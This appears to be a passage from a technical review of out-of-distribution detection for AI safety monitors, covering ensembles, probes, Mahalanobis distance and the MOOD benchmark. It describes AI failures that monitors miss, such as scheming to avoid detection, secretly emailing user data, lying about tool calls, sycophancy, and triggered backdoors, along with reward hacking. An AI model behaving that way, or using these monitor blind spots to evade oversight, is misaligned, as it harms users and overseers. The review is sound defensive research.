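Detection can improve even when the networks in an ensemble disagree less. When Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images of clothing, but the AUROC for separating the two rose slightly. Christensen and colleagues found the same pattern as they increased network size from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, fell to about 20% of total uncertainty, while detection of image classes left out of training improved. Detection depends on unfamiliar inputs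 producing more disagreement than familiar ones, which can happen even if all the values are small. However, the developer has to set a new threshold for each model.

Some ensembles fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs because their members barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process data about connected items, such as traffic sensors. Separately trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even under a covariate shift that increased their errors.

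*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for language models. It divides the avoidable part of a model's prediction error into two components. The visible component is the error that disappears when several models pool their predictions, which can only happen if they disagree. The invisible component is the error that remains after pooling, including mistakes all the models share.

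According to the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces visible error by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. Invisible error falls faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks with scale but reveals a growing share of the models' error. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much error is unavoidable. Disagreement could also be several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as an unfamiliarity score should be.

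These results apply mainly to models with separate training histories. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split one partly trained model into several copies and continued training each on the same data in a different order, much of the disagreement was gone. Their fitted formula is

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Copies of a model that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independent models, and copies that share the first 90% of training disagree about 82% less. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. Pairs of adapters disagreed a half to a quarter as much as fully retrained copies from the same starting point. Probes in an ensemble share even more, since they all use the same language model. The formula describes next-word prediction rather than harm detection, so it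 doesn't give a number for probes, but it suggests that ensembles that take little compute to build lose much of the disagreement that makes independent ones useful.

### Training members to disagree

A developer can make the monitors differ on purpose, for example by training each on a different layer or data source. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that unfamiliar scans stood out at different depths in a network, so probes on different layers may miss different inputs. But some layers and datasets produce worse probes, which adds disagreement on familiar inputs too.

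Another approach adds disagreement to the training objective. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel in the desert, so a classifier could fit the labels using either the animal or the background. The method trains several output layers, called heads, on the same network. All the heads are trained to fit the labelled photographs and to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled ones. One head may then learn to use the animal and another the background, and they will disagree about a cow in the desert.

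The method requires independent heads because two heads that always give opposite answers may still rely on the same feature. For a safety monitor, the equivalent of independent heads would be one probe that responds to harmful intent and another that responds to the topics and phrasing common in the harmful examples.

The choice of unlabelled inputs is critical. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* warns that forcing members to disagree on the training data can make them fit that data poorly. It instead uses unlabelled OOD data or training examples altered so heavily that their labels no longer apply. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach with aerial and satellite images. During training, it blurs each image with probability 0.3, then rewards the heads for correct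 answers on clean images and for disagreement on blurred ones.

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) treats inconsistent predictions as a sign that an input belongs to none of the known classes. But heads trained to disagree about blurred images may not disagree about a sharp image of something new. For text, the equivalent of blurring might be shuffling the words, and heads trained that way could detect gibberish well but miss a fluent attack.

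Monitors could be trained to disagree on user traffic, which is more realistic than a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. But most of that traffic is familiar and harmless, so rewarding disagreement on it could cause constant false alarms. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train for disagreement without a separate OOD dataset.

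Forced disagreement can also arise because the members have become worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a diversity penalty on their language models, disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual members became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them.

### Covariance last-layer ensembles

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no unlabelled data. Like an ensemble of probes, it puts many small classifiers, called heads, on the features of a frozen network. The main version has 32 heads. Each head converts the features into a short vector, called an embedding, and computes its class scores from it.

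An earlier remedy for agreement pushes the heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular. With two-layer heads this has almost no effect on predictions, because the second layer can undo it. The new method acts on the embeddings instead. For every training example, it joins the embeddings of all the heads into one long row of numbers, centred so that each column averages zero. These rows form a matrix Z, and training adds the penalty

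(1/KD) · ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²,

where K is the number of heads, D the length of each embedding, N the number of examples and I the identity matrix. ZᵀZ/N is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Pulling it towards I keeps every number's variance near 1 and its correlation with every other number near 0, so the heads can't all compute the same thing. The classification loss still rewards each head for correct labels.

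The table gives AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD ones are house numbers, handwritten digits and textures. All the ensembles use mutual information as their score.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with different starting weights only | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Two-layer heads without the penalty | 0.725 | 0.758 |
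| Heads with perpendicular weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| The network's own confidence | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.920 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The covariance penalty was clearly better than the other ways to build the ensemble. But it only matched the network's own confidence, and the nearest-neighbour distance beat it on both kinds of image. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their method doesn't need to keep the training set. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 4 reduced AUROC to 0.765 and 0.833.

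More disagreement did not always improve detection. On a weaker image network, Gillis and colleagues compared ten heads with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' predictions, was 0.00005 with perpendicular weights, 0.009 with the covariance penalty and 0.022 for the separate networks. The penalty also made the predicted probabilities more accurate. But it gave a lower AUROC than perpendicular weights did, at 0.591 against 0.644 for near-OOD images and 0.605 against 0.679 for far-OOD images. The researchers attribute the lower AUROC to the poor quality of the network's features.

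Their test on text is the closest to an activation monitor. They trained the heads on averaged activations from DistilBERT, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts into five topics. On posts from five related topics, AUROC was 0.752 with the covariance penalty and 0.773 with perpendicular weights. On posts with their words shuffled, the scores were about equal, at 0.881 and 0.886. There is no evidence yet that the covariance penalty helps on language-model activations, although results may be better on larger models, since DistilBERT is far smaller than the models developers monitor today.

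### Evidence from reward models

Reward models provide more evidence on language. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and developers fit it on pairs of answers in which people chose the better one. As the language model learns to get high scores, it can drift towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. If several reward models in an ensemble disagree about such an answer, the developer can lower the answer's reward.

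*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2024) found that using an ensemble of reward models reduces overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because an answer can still score too high when all the members make the same error.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

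- **Separate heads:** 20 small neural networks on the activations of a frozen language model, each with a penalty for moving away from its own random starting weights.
- **LoRA adapters:** an ensemble of eight.
- **Dropout:** one fine-tuned model, run 20 times with different random parts of its final activation switched off.
- **A Bayesian linear head:** a single linear layer on frozen activations, with a Laplace approximation.

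Each method gives an answer a range of plausible rewards. A preference between two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. Methods gain points for confident preferences that are right and lose points for those that are wrong. The researchers trained the methods on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark.

The Bayesian linear head, a single linear layer with a posterior, did best in most settings, although the 20 separate heads beat it after training on one of the datasets. Ensembles therefore had no consistent advantage over this much simpler method. The study tested whether the models were confidently wrong about preferences, so it doesn't show which method would best recognise an unfamiliar input.

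The starting model had a larger effect than the method. Both methods that use frozen activations improved greatly when the language model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. On a general-purpose model, they did worse than the LoRA adapters and dropout, which can change the activations to suit the task. An activation monitor normally has to use the deployed model's activations as they are, so its developer can't count on that improvement.

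## Which methods caught unforeseen failures in direct tests?

Few researchers have tested whether unfamiliarity scores help a safety monitor catch kinds of bad behaviour that its developer didn't foresee. The most direct test is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built by leaving seven known types of failure out of the training data. Adding unfamiliarity scores to a guard model raised the average share of these failures caught from 31% to as much as 39%. But the scores hardly helped with three of the seven types, and one of them caused false alarms on nearly all harmless text in a new language.

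### How the benchmark works

A monitor in MOOD may use only a pretrained language model and the benchmark's own training data, which consists of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples. To create the conversations, Feng and colleagues took opening prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model write responses with varying levels of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each response was.

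The test data contains seven types of failure. In the first four rows of the table, the prompts differ from those in training. In the last three, the prompts are ordinary but the assistant gives a new kind of final response.

| Type of failure | What happens | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example in a simple code, and the assistant complies | 583 |
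| Missing tools | The assistant says that a failed or non-existent tool call worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's reasoning contains a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
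| Controlling | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

To check that these failures were missing from the training data, the researchers had a language model look for each type's defining property in samples of the test conversations and the labelled training conversations. It found the property in at least 92.8% of the test conversations of every type. In the training conversations the figure was usually around 1% or less, with a maximum of 7.8% for controlling responses, and most of those matches were the language model's mistakes.

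Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22. A monitor that flagged conversations at random at that rate would have a recall of 1%.

### Combining a guard model with an unfamiliarity score

Feng and colleagues added the two scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

The weight λ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Typical Mahalanobis distances were between 50 and 100, while the guard model's raw scores were much smaller. The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% FPR. This rule uses no examples of the held-out failures, so a developer could apply it to a real monitor.

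They tried two main unfamiliarity scores. One was the Mahalanobis distance, fitted on the guard model's activations for safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the t-th token a probability p_t based on the text before it, the usual definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_t),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict entire safe conversations, then used its average perplexity per token as the score. Conversations unlike the training data should be harder to predict. This method reads the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it is a useful comparison for an activation monitor.

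Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is better at detecting failures that affect many tokens than failures confined to a few. Suppose a familiar conversation of 500 tokens has a perplexity of 5. If half of its tokens had a perplexity of 20 instead, the conversation's perplexity would double to 10. If only ten tokens were strange, with a perplexity of 1,000 each, it would rise to 5.6.

### Results by type of failure

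The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The ensemble uses the highest score from five guard models. Feng and colleagues average recall over eight test sets, one for each of the seven new types of failure and one for unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Type of failure | Guard model | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
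| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the seven types** | **31.3%** | **29.5%** | **36.3%** | **38.1%** | **39.2%** |
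| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Average of all eight test sets** | **38.8%** | **37.1%** | **43.1%** | **44.8%** | **45.7%** |

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. Both unfamiliarity scores helped, and combining them gave the best average. Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often, especially jailbreaks and scheming.

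Perplexity worked well on sycophancy, where flattering language makes many tokens surprising. It did not help with the two kinds of tool deception, where only a few tokens are unusual. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%. Averaging two scores can hide the signal when only one of them detects the failure.

No method caught more than 14.7% of any type of tool deception or insecure code. That result, for hidden tool calls, came from a language model that the researchers prompted to rate each conversation against a written set of principles. But its average recall was only 18.2%, and the same approach had a recall of 0% with each of the five other base models. These models sometimes gave very low ratings to familiar safe conversations, so the threshold had to be extremely strict.

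The benefit of the Mahalanobis distance also depended on the threshold. It raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a stricter FPR of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. These figures are approximate because they come from an appendix whose results at 1% differ from the main results by up to two points. A large service would probably need an FPR well below 1%, where the benefit could be very small.

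### Whose activations did the monitor read?

These tests used activations from the guard model, not from the model being monitored. This matters because an activation monitor adds little compute only if it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Training a guard model to separate safe from unsafe conversations also changes its activations, which may make the distance more useful.

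Feng and colleagues compared the guard model's activations with those of the pretrained Gemma model it started from. In every case, they added the resulting distance to the same guard score, which had an average recall of 38.8% on its own.

| How the activations were combined over tokens | Pretrained model | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Maximum of each number | 40.0% | 40.6% |
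| Last token only | 39.4% | 44.8% |

Only the guard model's last token gave a large improvement. The researchers point out that the guard model makes its prediction from that token, so training concentrates safety information there. With the pretrained model's activations, the distance added at most 1.2 points. A deployed assistant has been trained further than a pretrained model, but this result is a reason to doubt that its activations would give the full gain.

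### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The guard model's average recall rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both unfamiliarity scores to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest guard model, which is about 20 times its size. The largest Qwen monitor reached 43.6% with the Mahalanobis distance.

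The trend was less clear for Gemma 2. With both unfamiliarity scores, recall rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers suspect that their training settings, which were the same for all sizes, didn't suit the largest model. But the guard model alone improved slightly from 9 to 27 billion parameters, so recall fell because the unfamiliarity scores helped less. The rule for λ may be partly responsible, because it would give the scores almost no weight if even a small λ reduced recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

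A developer might instead try to cover more failures in the training data. To test this, the researchers trained more guard models on Gemma 2 9B, adding some of the failure types to the training set. For each remaining type, they compared six models, each trained with one of the other types, with a single model trained with all six. They counted a conversation as caught by the separate models if any of the six flagged it.

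| Type of failure | Original guard model | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

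Some of the improvement over the original model comes from the similarity of the test sets, since learning about one kind of tool deception helps with the other. Both new columns include that benefit, so any advantage of the single model should come from the variety of its training. The advantage was large for scheming and hidden tool calls but small or absent for the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

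However, the comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six separate models has its own 1% FPR, so together they can flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single model had about the same recall or better on most types with an FPR of 1%. Its recall averaged 52% over the seven types, compared with 39% from adding both unfamiliarity scores to the original guard model. But the result varied with the base model. The largest Qwen model caught only 0.5% of hidden tool calls after it was trained on all the other types.

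### The cost in false alarms

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar text. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

But the same combined score flagged only 2.7% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a failed tool call. The distance responded strongly to a change of language but barely to a change in honesty, so a developer who reviewed every flag would see a lot of harmless foreign text and very little deception.

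Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance's reference set reduced the false positive rate to 7.6%, and average recall over the eight test sets stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the distance divides the squared shift in each direction by the reference set's variance there. If a share f of the reference set has the same large shift s in some direction, those examples add about f·s² to the variance, so the ratio can't exceed about 1/f, however large s is. With 20 examples among 50,000, for instance, the limit would be 2,500, the square of a typical distance of 50.

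This is encouraging for developers who can review flagged conversations and add the harmless ones. But 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%, and every new language or topic might need its own examples. The test also included no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the updated distance would still help catch them.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

MOOD tests whether a monitor can catch a new kind of bad conversation. Other researchers have tested whether a monitor can detect that a model is producing its output in an abnormal way, even if the output looks ordinary. This kind of detection is called mechanistic anomaly detection. A developer collects inputs on which the model is known to work normally, then flags inputs for which the model's internal processing looks different.

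To test this, researchers need models that are known to work abnormally on some inputs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, but to use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. For a sum, the rule might be a simple shortcut that sometimes gives the right answer. The researchers fitted detectors only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether they could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This is a good test of false alarms, because a useful detector must accept Alice's hard questions as normal after seeing only her easy ones. The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.94.

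A detector could get that result just by noticing the name in the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group behind these models, therefore made a harder version with several names for each character. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names that signaled correct answers and 16 that signaled the unreliable rule. The trusted set contained 4 of the names that signaled correct answers and the easiest quarter of questions. The test used 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks.

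The researchers tested detectors in two settings:

- **Online:** the detector has only the trusted set and must score each new input as it arrives.
- **Offline:** the detector also has the whole collection of test inputs, without labels, and can look for patterns among them.

The offline setting is easier if there are only a few kinds of abnormal input, because the detector can find many similar examples. EleutherAI points out that this advantage may disappear if every anomaly is different. A monitor that has to stop a dangerous failure the first time it happens must work online.

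The best offline method used a quantum entropy score. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has equal variance in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test inputs vary unusually widely. The table compares it with two online scores that also use the model's activations.

| Setting | Score | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
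| Online | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Offline | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages combine very good results with very poor ones. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC across detectors was at least 0.86 for both models. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama. On judging the sentiment of a text, detection was close to chance for both models, at 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama.

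Detection on Llama was also near or below chance on three other tasks, but Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently in those tasks, so there was little to detect. More generally, detection tended to be better when the names affected the model's answers more. This doesn't explain every failure, because Llama did learn the unreliable rules for the population and sentiment tasks.

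One task contained an accidental shift in its answers. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC on this task was 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. A detector that had seen almost only true statements may have treated the harmless change to false ones as the anomaly.

### Different scores made the same distinctions

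Johnston and colleagues compared how well different detectors worked on each combination of task and layer. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so they succeeded and failed on the same combinations, although the first assumes a single Gaussian and the second uses only nearby examples. A third score, which counts sparse autoencoder features that were never active on the trusted set, had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance.

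Success depended largely on how far apart the normal and abnormal activations were. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two groups' centres was less than 1% of their total variance, and few did badly when it was more than 10%. To get a signal less dependent on the activations, the researchers estimated how much each part of the network affected the final answer. A detector based on these effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance and sometimes did better than chance where activation-based detectors failed. But it was worse overall on Llama, and simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

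It is also unclear what the detectors responded to. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the unreliable rule gave the correct answer and 0.79 where it gave a wrong one. The method is meant to detect an abnormal process even when the answer is correct, but the same result would occur if the detector had recognised a general difference between the two groups of names.

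Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a similar contrast with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. They trained Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile response whenever the prompt contained a special tag. The Mahalanobis distance detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.78 early in training and 0.94 after the model had learned the behaviour thoroughly. In a harder version, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile response only if the user was a software engineer. The model learned this almost perfectly, but the distance's AUROC was 0.55.

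Their own method did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the harder backdoor. Instead of comparing activations, it makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the loss on each input changes. The score for an input x is

average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x),

where the correlation is taken over the changed versions of the model. The loss on x measures how strongly each version still supports the original output. If x relies on the same internal process as the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low score indicates an anomaly. The method requires many runs of the model and is much more expensive than an activation monitor. But its success shows that the model did process the two groups of prompts differently, in a way that the Mahalanobis distance missed.

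### Probes that predict wrong answers

Two large studies from 2026 tested how well probes predict, under distribution shift, whether a language model's answer is wrong. They provide evidence about which design choices help a probe keep working on unfamiliar inputs. They don't measure how well a monitor recognises those inputs, because a model can get a familiar question wrong or an unfamiliar one right.

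Stacey and colleagues' study of more than 2,000 probes, discussed in the first section, found that some choices matter only after a shift. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shifted column averages the scores under a mild shift and a stronger one.

| Activations used by the probe | In-distribution | Shifted |
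|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, mean over response tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last layer, mean over response tokens | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Middle layer, last response token | 0.57 | 0.20 |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would see little difference between these probes. The advice to average over tokens conflicts with the MOOD results, where the last token worked best. But the guard model in MOOD had learned to make its prediction from the last token, and a general-purpose model has no token with that role.

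Stacey and colleagues also tested using the Mahalanobis distance to combine a probe with the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gave to its answer. They relied more on confidence the farther an input was from the probe's training data. The table shows the results for short answers from Llama.

| Probe's training data | Probe | Model's confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
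| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Several other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The distance was accurate enough to show when the probe was no longer useful, and this worked because the model's confidence was a good alternative. On long answers, confidence was no better than chance, and neither was the combination after any shift. The method also ranks each input against the whole test set, so it would need adapting for online monitoring. Feeding distances directly into a probe worked less well. One such probe scored 0.30 in-distribution and −0.15 when its training data came from a single other dataset for the same task.

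Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input in *From Signals to Transfer*, using five language models and seven datasets. Raw activations and measures of attention worked best when the training and test data matched, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. When the task changed, raw activations lost much of their advantage, while more compressed inputs, such as the spread of the activations or the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, kept more of their performance.

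Srey and colleagues found that more flexible probes generally did worse after a shift than linear ones, while Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less robust. Stacey and colleagues also got poor results from probes trained on token probabilities. These differences probably depend on the datasets and training methods. Both studies found that performance on familiar data is a poor guide to performance after a shift.

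### Comparing the tests

Mahalanobis distance is the only unfamiliarity score used in all the main tests of detection on language models, including the one by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

| Study | Source of the activations | Reference set | Result for the Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Guard model | Safe conversations | Raised average recall at 1% FPR from 38.8% to 44.8% |
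| Chen and colleagues | Monitored model | Safe examples | AUROC 0.89; recall of 48% at 5% FPR |
| Johnston and colleagues | Monitored model | Easy questions answered correctly | AUROC 0.82 on Mistral, 0.74 on Llama |
| Keenan and colleagues | Monitored model | Prompts without the trigger | AUROC 0.94 for a fixed tag, 0.55 for a type of user |

The numbers in the last column can't be ranked because Feng and colleagues measured the benefit of adding the distance to a guard model, while the others measured the distance alone, mainly by AUROC.

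Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they suggest that the choice of activations matters more than the choice of formula. In MOOD, taking the activations from a different token or model removed most of the benefit. Changing the layer greatly affected the probes that predicted wrong answers. By contrast, very different formulas gave nearly the same results on the quirky models, and Chen and colleagues found only small differences between the Mahalanobis distance and the best alternatives.

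A test without new harmless text can make an unfamiliarity score look like a much better harm detector than it is. Chen and colleagues first counted only familiar text as harmless, and their simpler sparse-feature detector had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94, depending on the model. When they added two new kinds of harmless text, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of the six models the detector was worse than chance at separating unsafe inputs from harmless ones.

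None of these studies included a Gaussian process probe or any other Bayesian probe. The latent variance of a Bayesian linear probe is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, so the two would probably succeed and fail on many of the same inputs. They could differ when the reference set is small, because the prior has the most influence then. To compare them directly, researchers would need to fit both on the same activations from the monitored model, then measure recall on unforeseen failures and false alarms on new harmless text at the same threshold.

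## Why can unfamiliar inputs look familiar from the inside?

In the direct tests, very different unfamiliarity scores often succeeded and failed on the same tasks. One explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors built on a trained classifier measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features (the activations near the end of the network) are far from those seen in training. An uncertainty score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which of its known labels to assign. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so a detector can work as designed and still miss unfamiliar inputs.

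### Differences the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained an image network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, which were not in the training data. The network classified 95% of familiar images correctly, but the distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely because training never required it to separate the two, a problem called feature collapse. Confidence can fail for the same reason. A network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

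To estimate how much error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. For four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features.

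"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, and the oracle used only the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that some unfamiliar scans stood out much more at other depths, so a monitor that reads several layers may be able to use differences that this oracle couldn't.

### Too many directions to choose from

Even if the features do contain the difference, a distance score may miss it because the features also vary in irrelevant directions. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues ranked directions by how much the familiar and unfamiliar images together varied along them, then kept only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average (on a scale of 100). For the vision transformers, it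 closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

A developer can't do this in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs. The 32 directions that helped the distance detect new kinds of object also made it worse at detecting textures and photographs of wildlife. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, gave little or no improvement for the vision transformers.

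A better model of the familiar data doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

(p(x | unfamiliar) × share of unfamiliar inputs) / (p(x | familiar) × share of familiar inputs).

A density model estimates only p(x | familiar), how probable an input is among familiar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, that ranking would score 0.08, while distance from 0 would still score 0.86. Distance is a reasonable compromise when the direction of the shift is unknown, but a detector that uses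 the direction when it is known would do better.

A developer could instead train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

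### Ambiguous inputs that look new

Uncertainty scores can also fail because familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the classifier is often unsure which one the label refers to. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from photographs of new kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, so detection was close to chance.

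Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, each of the four uncertainty scores accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Using its features, the oracle still had an AUROC below 0.95 on new kinds of object. The best practical detector did clearly worse than the oracle at every model size.

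Detecting unfamiliar images remains difficult with more recent image models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of eight models, using unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. The best combination paired a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 64% of the unfamiliar ones.

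Unfamiliar inputs are especially hard to detect when they belong to the same narrow subject as the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single domain. A detector using Mahalanobis distance on the features of a separate "teacher" model accepted only 1% of images from other domains as familiar, but 81% of unfamiliar images from the same domain. A monitor for cyberattacks faces a similar problem, since a new kind of attack may resemble known requests far more than it resembles an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe.

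Some failures reported in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a response to Li and colleagues, found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper also found a gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on a different set of tests, which supports the main critique.

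### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear as data grow?

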